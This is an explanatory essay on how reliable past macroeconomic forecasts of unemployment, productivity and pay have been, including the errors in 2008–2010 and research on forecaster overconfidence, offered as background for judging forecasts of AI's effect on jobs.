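# What past macroeconomic forecasting errors imply for forecasts of AI's effect on jobs

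## What do economists forecast about work, and how do they do it?

Macroeconomic forecasts are predictions about a whole economy, such as how much it will produce, how many people will have jobs, and how fast prices and pay will rise. Governments use them in planning budgets, and central banks use them in setting interest rates. Economists and others now also forecast how artificial intelligence will affect employment, and their forecasts range from almost no effect to mass unemployment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged the effects on the US labour market so far to be small and somewhat mixed. Present data cannot settle the disagreement, because this finding is consistent both with forecasts of almost no effect and with forecasts of large effects that have yet to arrive.

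Forecasters' past record is one of the few other sources of evidence. Economists have published predictions of unemployment, productivity and pay for decades, and anyone can compare them with what happened.

### What the numbers measure

In US statistics, people are unemployed only if they are available for work and are either looking for it or expecting to be recalled from a temporary layoff. The labour force is everyone aged 16 or over who has a job or is unemployed, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed, and the participation rate is the share of the adult population that is in the labour force. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, forecasts in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that the participation rate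 will fall from 62.5 percent in 2025 to 61.9 percent in 2036 as the make-up of the population changes.

The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, so it can miss some displacement. Displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks to a technology or a competitor, whether or not the workers later find something else. In an imaginary town of 1,000 adults, 600 have jobs and 25 are looking for one. Over a year, 60 of the 600 workers lose their jobs to new software. How the unemployment rate changes depends on whether those 60 find other jobs, keep looking or stop looking.

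| | In work | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 | 25 | 4.0% | 62.5% |
| All 60 find other jobs | 600 | 25 | 4.0% | 62.5% |
| 36 find other jobs; 24 stop looking, as does one person who was already unemployed | 576 | 24 | 4.0% | 60.0% |
| None finds a job and all keep looking | 540 | 85 | 13.6% | 62.5% |

Displacement is equally large in every case, but only the last case would make headlines. So a forecast that AI will displace a tenth of workers and a forecast of unemployment near 4 percent can both be right.

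Even the 60 who all found work may have taken a pay cut. Nominal wages are the amounts on the payslip, and real wages are those amounts adjusted for rising prices. In its January update, CBO (2026) expected private-sector wages and salaries to rise 3.5 percent during 2026 and consumer prices to rise 2.7 percent, so real wages would rise about 0.8 percent.

Productivity also has two versions. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise simply because workers have more equipment, so economists also calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that more hours and more capital do not account for:

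TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital, roughly two-thirds and one-third. If output grows 3 percent, hours 1 percent and capital 2 percent, TFP growth is 3 − 0.67 − 0.67, or about 1.7 percent, while labour productivity grows about 2 percent. Heavy spending on data centres adds to capital, so it could raise labour productivity without raising TFP much. TFP is a remainder that nobody observes directly, so it includes any mistake in measuring output, hours or capital.

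### Who makes the forecasts

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US poll that began in 1968 and includes forecasters from businesses, universities and nonprofit institutions. Blue Chip Economic Indicators is a monthly publication with more than 40 private-sector forecasts. Staff economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, write a forecast before every meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates. The Committee's members publish their own projections four times a year.

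CBO forecasts the economy mainly to help project the federal budget. For example, its economists need a forecast of wages and salaries to predict income tax receipts (Arnold 2018, *How CBO Produces Its 10-Year Economic Forecast*). They assume that current laws will generally stay in place, so even their central forecast is conditional.

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010. It forecasts more than 100 economic variables five years ahead, because tax and spending depend on so many of them. The law requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, and its latest assessment is the *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the agency that measures US unemployment, uses a different method to project employment in each occupation ten years ahead.

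The major forecasters are about equally accurate on economy-wide numbers. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017) compared forecasts from the Federal Reserve's policy committee, the Fed's staff, CBO, the White House, Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters over 1996 to 2015. Their typical errors usually differed by only a tenth or two of a percentage point. They also tended to be wrong together, with correlations between their errors mostly between 0.85 and 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Agreement among forecasters is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Their errors may be similar partly because they read one another's forecasts. CBO's economists draw on the major commercial forecasting services, according to *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), and OBR's staff consult the Bank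 of England and the International Monetary Fund, among others.

### How forecasters build a forecast

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) described its procedure in unusual detail in *Forecasting the economy* (2011). Staff start work about two months before publication and go through several rounds, passing results back and forth between the economic forecast and the forecast of the public finances.

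Forecasters begin by estimating the current state of the economy, which is hard because official data arrive late and statisticians keep revising them. For the current quarter and the next, the OBR's staff use monthly figures for services, industry and construction, business surveys, and news such as heavy snow. Jacobs (2026), in *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, found that the unemployment rate and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills are the two releases that matter most when professionals revise their short-term forecasts. Unemployment news especially affects their forecasts of growth and unemployment.

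They also have to judge how much slack the economy has, or the output gap, which is the difference between what the economy produces and what it could produce with stable inflation. Nobody can observe what it could produce, so the OBR's staff infer the gap from signs such as how many firms report trouble recruiting and how fast earnings are growing.

Then come the estimated relationships, which are equations that economists fit to past data. Two of them matter most for work. One links output to unemployment, and goes by the name of Okun's law after the economist Arthur Okun. In simplified form, with a round number for the strength of the link:

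change in unemployment rate = −0.5 × (output growth − normal growth)

If normal growth is 2 percent and output stands still for a year, unemployment rises by one percentage point. The other equation links unemployment to pay, on the reasoning that employers have to bid up wages when few people are looking for work:

wage growth = expected inflation + productivity growth − 0.5 × (unemployment rate − normal rate)

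If expected inflation is 2 percent, productivity growth is 1.5 percent and unemployment is one point above normal, wages grow 3 percent. The OBR's actual wage equation also includes other variables, such as taxes and the share of workers in unions, and its staff treat the result as one guide among several.

Some forecasters prefer purely statistical models, which extrapolate patterns in the data with little economic theory. The OBR's economists concede that these models often fit the data better, especially over short horizons, but object that they don't explain why unemployment would rise and are hard to use for answering a minister's "what if" questions.

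Current data are little help in predicting 2032, so for later years forecasters rely on long-run averages and trends. OBR's staff assume that unemployment, participation and hours return to their underlying trends, that the output gap closes, and that in the long run real earnings grow in line with output per worker. CBO's economists do much the same. They expect unemployment to reach 4.6 percent in 2026 and return to 4.2 percent by 2032. The latter is their estimate of the "noncyclical" rate, meaning the rate when the economy is in neither boom nor slump, so the 2032 figure is closer to an assumption than a finding. If a technology were to raise unemployment permanently, the forecast would reflect it only if CBO's economists had first raised their estimate of the noncyclical rate.

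CBO's long-run forecast of total factor productivity (TFP) growth also starts from past data. As Betz (2025) explained in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, CBO's economists take a weighted average of the past 25 years, then add the effects of anything that departs significantly from that period. CBO already includes gains from AI in its growth forecast. In January, it listed the adoption of generative AI among the factors supporting economic growth in 2027 and 2028.

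The last step is judgement, although in practice forecasters use it at every stage. At any given time, some of the model's equations will have failed to explain the recent past. The forecaster has to work out why, and then decide whether the unexplained part will persist, grow or fade. Two people with the same model can therefore produce very different forecasts, as OBR acknowledges in the notes on its model. OBR's *How do you produce your economy forecast* says that the model "does not drive the results" but keeps the judgements consistent with one another. If OBR's staff predict output growth of 2 percent and growth in hours of 0.5 percent, they have also implicitly predicted productivity growth of about 1.5 percent. If that looks implausible, they go back and change something.

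### How to score a forecast

Most published forecasts are point forecasts, single numbers such as CBO's 4.6 percent, but forecasters do not all mean the same thing by them. CBO's economists aim for the middle of the likely outcomes, and the Fed's policymakers give the outcome they think most likely. The difference is usually small, but it grows when the risks are lopsided. Suppose an economist sees an 80 percent chance of 4.5 percent unemployment and a 20 percent chance that AI drives it to 10 percent. The most likely outcome is 4.5 percent and the average is 5.6 percent, so the economist could publish either number.

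A density forecast assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, as the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its respondents to do for some variables. A range with a stated probability is a cruder version. For example, the Congressional Budget Office gives roughly a two-thirds chance that unemployment in 2026 will be between 3.9 and 5.4 percent.

A scenario forecast predicts what will happen under a stated condition, for example "if AI progress is rapid, unemployment reaches 8 percent". Scenarios help people plan, but they are hard to score. If AI progress turns out to be slow, this example can't be tested.

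Economists usually judge point forecasts by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Suppose a forecaster predicts 4.5 percent unemployment three years running, and the actual rates are 4.3, 4.7 and 5.5 percent. The misses (actual minus forecast) are −0.2, +0.2 and +1.0. Their squares are 0.04, 0.04 and 1.00, which average 0.36, so the root mean squared error is 0.6 percentage points. That is higher than the average size of the misses, about 0.47, because squaring gives the largest miss extra weight. The average with the signs included is +0.33. If that average stayed well above zero over many years, it would mean that the forecaster tended to predict too little unemployment. CBO (2023) used all of these measures to review its own record, along with the spread that contains two-thirds of its errors.

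Forecasters can also use past errors to set a range around a new forecast. According to *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, a band of one root mean squared error on either side of the Fed's median forecast should contain about 70 percent of outcomes. For the imaginary forecaster above, a new prediction of 4.5 percent would have a band from 3.9 to 5.1 percent. The Fed calculates its errors over a moving window of 20 years, which keeps old conditions from distorting the figure but makes it depend on whether the window includes a crisis. Forecasters can instead simulate a model many times with random shocks. They can also write down their own sense of how uncertain they are, but people, including experts, tend to be overconfident.

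Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If someone publishes twenty ranges, each with a claimed 70 percent chance of containing the outcome, about fourteen should contain it. Only nine would suggest overprecision, meaning the ranges are too narrow, while all twenty would suggest they are too wide to be much use. Telling skill from luck takes many forecasts, but a body that forecasts next year's unemployment gets only one outcome a year.

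All of this scoring relies on the future resembling the period that produced the errors. That assumption holds through ordinary shocks. When oil prices jump, for example, output falls and unemployment rises by roughly the amount in the equation. But a structural shock changes how the economy works, so the old relationships stop holding. If companies learned to run their offices with far fewer people, output might grow 3 percent in a year while unemployment rose by one percentage point. The output equation above would have predicted a half-point fall in unemployment.

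Forecasters have the most trouble with location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average level around which a series moves. The OBR's economists wrote in 2011 that forecast failure usually comes from these shifts, or from changes in the growth rates of variables that a model takes as given, and that only the forecaster's judgement can correct for them. If the normal unemployment rate moved from 4.2 to 6 percent, a forecaster who kept predicting a return to 4.2 would forecast too low year after year, eventually by 1.8 points each time. In the first year or two, though, the rise would look like an ordinary recession, when the sensible forecast is that unemployment will come back down.

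## How large are forecast errors, and do forecasters know it?

Late in the year, professional forecasters can usually predict the unemployment rate for the final quarter to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Three years ahead, they typically miss by about 2 points. An economist who expects 5 percent unemployment in three years shouldn't be surprised by 3 percent or 7 percent.

These figures come from the economists David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip, who set out the Federal Reserve's method in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*. They scored the six major forecasters described earlier on their predictions of US conditions in each year from 1996 to 2015. They grouped the forecasts by quarter of release, because a forecaster in December has seen nine more months of news than one in March. The three-year figures use only forecasts from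 CBO, the White House and Blue Chip, because few of the six looked that far ahead.

The table gives the root mean squared error for the unemployment rate, in percentage points, averaged across the forecasters available.

| Forecast published in | Same year | Next year | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.53 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 1.98 |
| Second quarter | 0.39 | 1.26 | 1.80 | 2.01 |
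| Third quarter | 0.31 | 1.14 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
| Fourth quarter | 0.13 | 0.80 | 1.49 | 1.90 |

(The paper prints the first figure as 1.53, but the four forecasters' errors behind it average 0.53, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

The Fed staff's mid-December forecasts of unemployment at the end of the current year do well partly because the staff already have the October and November figures. Their forecasts for the end of the following year miss by about 0.8 percentage points, and forecasts for that same date made the previous winter miss by about 1.3.

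Errors in forecasts of output growth level off at about 2 percentage points within a year and a half. Unemployment errors keep increasing because unemployment is a level, so errors about output growth accumulate in it. Under the simplified version of Okun's law given earlier, if growth falls 2 points short of the forecast two years in a row, unemployment will be 1 point above its forecast after the first year and 2 points above it after the second.

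An error of 2 points is also as large as the normal variation in the unemployment rate. From 1996 to 2015, the rate averaged about 6 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far it typically strayed from its average) of 1.8 points. Someone who always forecast 6 percent would have done slightly better than the professionals three years ahead and about as well, or a little worse, two years ahead. That comparison is a bit unfair to the professionals, since nobody in 1996 knew what the average for the next twenty years would be. But it supports Reifschneider and Tulip's conclusion that the longer forecasts explain little if any of the variation in outcomes. Earlier researchers had found the same for other US forecasts and for other large economies.

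Forecasters mostly assume a return to normal in the later years of a forecast. Steil and Schuster (2026), in *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless*, found that the Fed's median inflation projections for two and three years ahead are almost always very close to its 2 percent target. They concluded that the projections mainly show the public what policymakers want. Unemployment has no official target, but the projections for it look similar.

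### Is any forecaster better than the rest?

Differences in accuracy between forecasters are probably too small to matter. Reifschneider and Tulip tested whether these differences were larger than luck would produce, using forecasts of conditions from 1984 to 2015. In almost 90 percent of the comparisons, they could not rule out luck. Several of the exceptions were forecasts for the current year, where the Fed's staff did best, but the staff finished their forecasts later than most others and so had more data.

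CBO's record is typical. Its forecasts from early in the year missed unemployment by 1.77 points two years ahead and 1.96 points three years ahead, compared with 1.72 and 2.00 for Blue Chip. CBO did somewhat worse on output growth three years ahead, with an error of 2.18 points to Blue Chip's 1.88, a difference of borderline statistical significance. CBO's assumption that current laws stay in place might be a handicap, although Reifschneider and Tulip expected this to make little difference over longer horizons. CBO's own 2023 review also found its forecasts about as accurate as those of the White House and Blue Chip. It traced many of the larger errors to events that all three failed to anticipate, such as recessions and changes in productivity trends.

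### How the Fed turns errors into ranges

The Fed's 70 percent band extends one past error on either side of its policymakers' median projection. The error it uses is the average for forecasts published in the same quarter and looking equally far ahead. In June 2026 the median policymaker expected unemployment of 4.3 percent at the end of 2026, 4.3 percent at the end of 2027 and 4.2 percent at the end of 2028, according to the FRED Blog, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs. Applying the second-quarter errors in the table gives these ranges:

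| End of | Median projection | Past error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4.3% | 0.39 | 3.9% to 4.7% |
| 2027 | 4.3% | 1.26 | 3.0% to 5.6% |
| 2028 | 4.2% | 1.80 | 2.4% to 6.0% |

The Fed's own ranges will differ, because its twenty-year window has moved on to cover 2006 to 2025.

The range for 2028 goes down to 2.4 percent. US unemployment has not been that low in any month since the modern series began in 1948, but it has often been above 6 percent. The method extends the range equally far above and below the forecast because it assumes that misses are symmetrical, which the unemployment record only weakly supports. For forecasts five or six quarters ahead, about 15 percent of outcomes fell outside the range, all of them above it. Reifschneider and Tulip thought this could be an accident of a small sample, since one severe recession accounts for many of the misses. They may be right,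 but recessions raise unemployment much faster than booms lower it, which is a good reason to expect the asymmetry to last.

The method also assumes that forecasts are unbiased, meaning that they are too high about as often as too low. This looks reasonable for unemployment, since the average error, with signs included, was never more than 0.3 points in either direction, even three years ahead.

Forecasts of short-term interest rates, however, were too high by 1.8 points on average at the longest horizon, and forecasters had been overpredicting them since the mid-1980s. Reifschneider and Tulip attribute part of this error to a slow fall in the economy's normal interest rate, perhaps by as much as 3 points over 25 years, which is a location shift of the kind described earlier. Blue Chip's forecasters noticed the decline and lowered their long-run forecasts from the early 1990s on, but rates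 were still lower than they predicted.

The size of the ranges depends heavily on which years supply the errors. Take an imaginary forecaster who typically misses by 0.8 points in an ordinary year, and who misses by 4 points in one crisis year out of twenty:

√((19 × 0.8² + 1 × 4²) / 20) = √1.41 ≈ 1.2

One crisis year raises the typical error from 0.8 to 1.2 points. Once that year drops out of the window of past errors, the published range shrinks back, although the economy may be no safer. The crisis also makes the range too wide for ordinary years. A band of 1.2 points on either side of the forecast would cover about 86 percent of outcomes in ordinary years but miss the crisis, so it would cover about 82 percent overall.

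In the actual record, between 73 and 85 percent of unemployment errors fell within the band, depending on the horizon, compared with the 68 percent expected under a normal distribution (the bell curve). Reifschneider and Tulip could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Their test was also easy to pass, because they checked the bands against the same years that had supplied the errors. A band built from the calmer years 1988 to 2007 would have been much narrower, and the Fed used roughly that period for the first ranges it published, in late 2007.

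Using 1996 to 2015 amounts to assuming that a financial crisis happens once every twenty years, and nobody knows whether that rate is right. The current window contains two very large shocks, the financial crisis and the pandemic, so today's ranges are based on the assumption that very large shocks are more common.

### Why averaging many forecasts does not fix this

If forecasters made independent mistakes, the average of a large panel would be very accurate, because the errors would cancel out. But the six forecasters' errors had correlations of around 0.9. Reifschneider and Tulip thought this unsurprising, because all forecasters use the past as a guide and so go wrong together when the economy responds to a shock in an unfamiliar way. Their examples were the pick-up in productivity growth in the late 1990s and the financial crisis.

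The cost of these shared mistakes follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each of N forecasters makes errors with variance s² (the average squared error, if the forecasts are unbiased) and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of N errors is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², all divided by N²:

variance of the mean = (N × s² + N(N − 1) × r × s²) / N² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

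With r = 0.9 and N = 40, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.1/40 = 0.9025. Its square root is 0.95, so averaging the forecasts reduces the typical error of a single forecaster by only 5 percent. A typical miss of 1.3 points would fall to about 1.24. Adding more forecasters would barely help, because the (1 − r)/N term is already close to zero. If the errors had been independent (r = 0), averaging forty forecasts would have cut the typical error by 84 percent.

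This example probably understates how much averaging improves on individual forecasts. Blue Chip and the Survey of Professional Forecasters already publish averages, and the averages of large panels are more alike than individual forecasts are. If individual errors had a correlation of only 0.6, both within and between panels, the errors of two forty-forecaster averages would still have a correlation of 0.6/0.61, or about 0.98. Averaging either panel would then cut the typical individual error by 22 percent.

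There is some evidence that individual forecasts can be very noisy. *The Wisdom of the Crowd?* (Weitz, 2026) compared forecasts of output growth by company finance chiefs with those of professional forecasters. The finance chiefs disagreed with one another three times as much as the professionals did, yet their average forecast was about as accurate because their individual errors cancelled out. Averaging can't remove errors that all forecasters share, and the errors that matter most in a structural shock are likely to be shared.

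### How sure are forecasters?

A forecaster can make large errors and still be well calibrated, provided that their stated ranges are wide enough. The density forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters make it possible to check. Respondents get a list of ranges, or bins, and spread 100 percent across them. A simplified answer for next year's output growth might look like this:

| Output growth | Below 0% | 0% to 1% | 1% to 2% | 2% to 3% | Above 3% |
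|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 55% | 20% | 5% |

This forecaster gives the 1 to 2 percent bin the highest probability, 55 percent. The forecaster is right if growth is 1.4 percent and wrong if it is 2.3 percent. A well-calibrated group of forecasters this confident would be right about 55 percent of the time.

Sandy Campbell and Don Moore, of the University of California, Berkeley, scored 16,559 forecasts from the survey, going back to 1968. On average, the forecasters were 53 percent confident and right 23 percent of the time. Even those who put 100 percent on a single bin were right only about two-thirds of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, so their calibration was no better.

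To avoid finding a pattern by accident, Campbell and Moore explored one half of the data, checked what they found against the other half, and gave priority to results that appeared in both, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024). They found that forecasters were too sure of their forecasts, but saw little sign that they were systematically optimistic about the economy. This excess certainty, called overprecision, is also common outside economics. In laboratory studies, ranges that people are 90 percent sure contain the true value do so as little as half the time, according to Soll, Palley and colleagues in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*.

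Scoring by bins treats a near miss the same as a large one. A forecaster who favours 1 to 2 percent gets no credit for growth of 2.1 percent. This doesn't excuse the gap between 53 and 23 percent, because a well-calibrated forecaster would allow for near misses by putting more probability on the next bin. But it makes the 23 percent a poor measure of how far off the forecasts were.

In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, bank economist Marco Del Negro and two colleagues compared forecasters' actual errors with the errors the forecasters expected. For surveys from 1982 to 2022, they estimated a full probability distribution from the probabilities each respondent assigned to ranges of outcomes. They then divided the squared error of each forecast by the variance of that distribution,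 which is the squared error the forecaster in effect expected. If someone predicts growth of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected squared error is 1. If growth turns out to be 0.5 percent, the actual squared error is 2.25, and so is the ratio. For a well-calibrated group, the ratio should average about 1.

For forecasts one to two years ahead, the average ratio was between two and four. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below one, so forecasters were, if anything, underconfident. The pattern held when Del Negro and his colleagues excluded the pandemic, although the degree of overconfidence changed. The estimates are imprecise. For output growth, the ratio was clearly above one only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and for inflation the margin of error included one at every forecast horizon.

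If errors follow a normal distribution, a range meant to hold 80 percent of outcomes will hold only about 63 percent when squared errors are twice what the forecaster expected, and about 48 percent when they are four times as large as expected. An 80 percent range extends 1.28 standard deviations to either side of the central forecast. When squared errors are twice what the forecaster expected, the true standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, times the stated one, so the range reaches only 1.28/1.41 = 0.91 true standard deviations on either side. When they are four times as large as expected, the true standard deviation is twice the stated one, and the range reaches 0.64. To hold 80 percent of outcomes, the range would have to be 1.4 times as wide in the first case and twice as wide in the second.

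The same arithmetic suggests that Campbell and Moore found even greater overconfidence. If a forecaster's errors are normally distributed, and they are 53 percent sure of a range centred on their forecast but right only 23 percent of the time, their errors are about two and a half times as large as they expect. I would not rely on that figure, because real bins are rarely centred on anyone's forecast, and the two studies cover different years and score forecasts differently. But both find that forecasters are too confident in forecasts more than a year ahead.

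Del Negro measured overconfidence only for output growth and inflation. Forecasters seem likely to be overconfident about unemployment too, since it depends so much on output growth. But some published ranges may not be too narrow. CBO sees a two-thirds chance that unemployment in 2026 will be within about 0.75 percentage points of its forecast. That margin is wider than the half-point error typical of unemployment forecasts made early in the year they covered, from 1996 to 2015.

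### Can forecasters tell when the future is unusually uncertain?

Forecasters who are too confident on average may still know when their forecasts are more uncertain than usual. Del Negro tested this in a second post, *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by checking whether larger stated uncertainty was followed by larger errors. He estimated a coefficient that would be 1 if the two rose in proportion, so that a forecaster who was 50 percent more uncertain made errors 50 percent larger, and 0 if stated uncertainty was unrelated to the errors.

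For output growth more than five quarters ahead, the coefficient was small, and Del Negro could not distinguish it from zero. For inflation at the longer horizons, it was between 0.2 and 0.5. With a coefficient of 0.3, a forecaster who was 50 percent more uncertain would make errors only about 13 percent larger. For forecasts three quarters ahead or less, the coefficient was close to 1 for both variables. Forecasters can recognize a turbulent period once it has started, but they can't predict one more than a year ahead.

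Forecasters also disagree widely about how uncertain the future is. In the same survey, some respondents put the standard deviation of next year's output growth below 1 percentage point, and others put it above 2. Del Negro found that at long horizons, forecasters who reported more uncertainty did not make larger errors than those who reported less.

In each set of projections, Fed policymakers say whether uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to the average of the past twenty years. Reifschneider and Tulip saw these answers as a practical way to allow for structural changes that nobody can measure in real time. In well over half of the sets of projections from late 2007 to 2016, most policymakers answered "higher". Some of those answers were surely right, because policymakers were at first comparing uncertainty with the calm years before the crisis. But the professional forecasters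 in Del Negro's data were bad at this kind of judgement at horizons beyond a year.

Forecasters may be overconfident because they trust their own information and judgement too much. Adam, Kuang and Xie, in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, split each change in a survey member's forecast into a part that public information could explain and a remainder, which reflects the forecaster's private information or judgement. Forecasters overreacted to the remainder for almost every variable and horizon. They also stuck too closely to their earlier beliefs.

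*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) recounts other economists' findings that the consensus (average) forecast underreacts to news even though individual forecasters typically overreact. Both can be true because each forecaster responds strongly to their own information but not to everyone else's, and averaging dilutes each response. When something important changes, a few forecasters may notice early, while the consensus takes several quarters to catch up.

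## What happened to unemployment forecasts in 2008, 2020 and 2022?

Economists rarely forecast a recession before the year it happens, and they usually underestimate its depth until that year is nearly over. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared forecasts of output growth with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted 153 recessions, defined as years in which a country's output fell. The private-sector forecasts they used were monthly averages of many forecasters' predictions, collected by the firm Consensus Economics.

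| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | Average overestimate of growth |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 0.4 points |

Predicting only 5 of 153 recessions is not as poor a record as it looks. Countries were in recession in only 12 percent of the years studied, so growth is nearly always the most likely outcome a year ahead. Forecasts for recession years will also look too optimistic when those years are picked out afterwards.

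The forecasts from April of the recession year are harder to excuse. Forecasters had cut their growth forecasts since October in 147 of the 153 cases, so they knew something was wrong, but on average they still expected growth 2 percentage points higher than it turned out to be. Forecasters had predicted a recession the previous April in only 8 of the 1,153 years without one.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than the private forecasters. Its economists missed 147 of the 153 recessions in forecasts made in April of the year before, and 40 in those made in October of the recession year. The private forecasters missed 148 and 35. The correlation between the two groups' errors was above 0.9.

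An and colleagues suggest three possible explanations. Forecasters may lack the information or the models to see a recession coming. They may have little reason to predict one, if a false alarm would hurt them more than a correct call would help them. Or they may be slow to change their minds. Forecasters also missed booms, and even in December of a boom year their growth forecasts were about 1.5 points too low, which suggests they weren't merely afraid to give bad news. An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information. The similarity between official and private misses supports this, because the IMF and private banks have different reputations to protect but see much the same data and use similar models.

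The US record is similar. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its members how likely output is to fall in the next quarter. Rekenthaler, in *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?*, found ten occasions since 1968 when their average answer rose above 30 percent. Eight of these matched recessions, but the warning usually came after the recession had begun. In August 1990, a month after a recession started, the forecasters put the chance of a fall in output at 17.9 percent, and by November at 41.5 percent. A lower threshold of 20 percent would have given earlier warnings in 1980 and 2007, but also several false alarms.

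### 2008 to 2010: unemployment far above every forecast

In February 2008, the survey's members saw a 47 percent chance that output would fall that quarter, but they still expected growth of 1.8 percent for the year and 2.8 percent for 2009, according to The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth* (2008). A recession had already begun in December 2007, but the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates US recessions, did not announce this until a year later, in its *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008).

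Unemployment forecasts for the end of 2009 rose in steps over the following eighteen months. The earliest in the table below was made by New York Fed staff in April 2008. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011) reported that it was 4.4 percentage points too low, which implies a forecast of about 5.6 percent. The policymakers' figures are from the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2008) and leave out the three highest and three lowest answers. The survey's medians are from the Philadelphia Fed's *Pessimism About Near-Term Growth Amid Deteriorating Conditions in the Labor Market* (2009). The Fed staff's forecast is from Equitable Growth's *Yes, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein Were Far on the Pessimistic* (2014). The Blue Chip average is from *From Recession to Recovery* (2009), congressional testimony by Romer, President Obama's chief economist.

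| Date | Forecaster | Unemployment forecast for the end of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | New York Fed staff | about 5.6% |
| June 2008 | Fed policymakers | 5.3% to 5.8% |
| October 2008 | Fed policymakers | 7.1% to 7.6% |
| November 2008 | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 7.7% |
| December 2008 | Fed staff in Washington | 8.2% |
| February 2009 | Survey of Professional Forecasters | 8.9% |
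| October 2009 | Blue Chip | 10.0% |
| | **Outcome** | **10.0%** |

The New York Fed's forecast missed by 4.4 percentage points, or more than 6 million unemployed people. Based on forecast errors since the mid-1980s, its forecasters could have expected to be within 0.7 points of the outcome about 70 percent of the time. If errors followed a normal distribution, a 4.4-point miss would be a six-standard-deviation event, with a probability of about one in a billion. More likely, the error band was too narrow because it came from an unusually calm period.

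The staff saw that the risks were lopsided, and in April 2008 they gave more weight to a severe downturn than the survey's members did. But they did not put the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one above 15 percent until the autumn. Robert Barro, a Harvard economist who advised the New York Fed, noted that US share prices had fallen about as far as they had in other countries that went on to suffer depressions. Allowing for that raised the estimated chance to about 50 percent. Barro improved the estimate by using evidence from more countries and more history, without a better model of the US economy.

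Potter listed three failures of analysis. The staff had found no convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, so they played down the risk of a large fall in prices. They had paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage lending, partly because they assumed financial markets were efficient. And they had underestimated how much problems in banks and the wider economy would make each other worse. He thought the biggest failure was complacency after two decades of stability.

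Poor data made forecasting harder in 2008. That December, the Fed's staff in Washington thought, based largely on published figures, that output had fallen by half a percent over the year. The official estimate is now a fall of 2¾ percent, according to *Forecasts of Economic Activity in the Great Recession* (Sahm, 2015). Unemployment figures, which barely change after publication, were a better guide. The staff took the sharp rise in unemployment as a sign that the economy was weaker than the spending data showed, and their December forecasts of the output gap for 2009 and 2010 were fairly accurate.

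Unemployment also rose more than output seemed to justify. Romer told Congress that output had fallen 3.8 percent in the year to mid-2009, and that unemployment is normally steady when output grows about 2.5 percent. The simplified version of Okun's law given earlier then predicts:

change in unemployment rate = −0.5 × (−3.8 − 2.5) ≈ 3.2 points

Unemployment actually rose 3.8 points, from 5.4 to 9.2 percent. Some of the gap disappeared when statisticians revised output down, but productivity had also risen during the recession, so firms were producing their output with fewer people than usual. Atlanta Fed (2009) found that unemployment had risen more than Okun's law implied, and that dating the start of the recession to mid-2008 would reduce the error but not eliminate it. So even a forecaster who knew future output would have predicted too little unemployment.

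In November 2008, the survey's members correctly predicted the month the recession would end, but they still underestimated unemployment at the end of 2009 by 2.3 percentage points. They estimated that the recession had begun in April and would last 14 months, as The Bond Buyer's *Professional Forecasters See 14-Month Recession* (2008) reported. That put the end in June 2009, the month the NBER later chose.

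Forecasters also expected a much quicker recovery than occurred. In October 2008, all 17 Fed policymakers thought that unemployment would be lower at the end of 2011 than at the end of 2009. Their highest projection for the end of 2011 was 7.3 percent, but the rate was about 8.6 percent. Sixteen said that uncertainty about unemployment was higher than normal, and 15 said the risk was that unemployment would be higher than they projected. They were right about both, but none of them projected more than 8 percent for the end of 2009.

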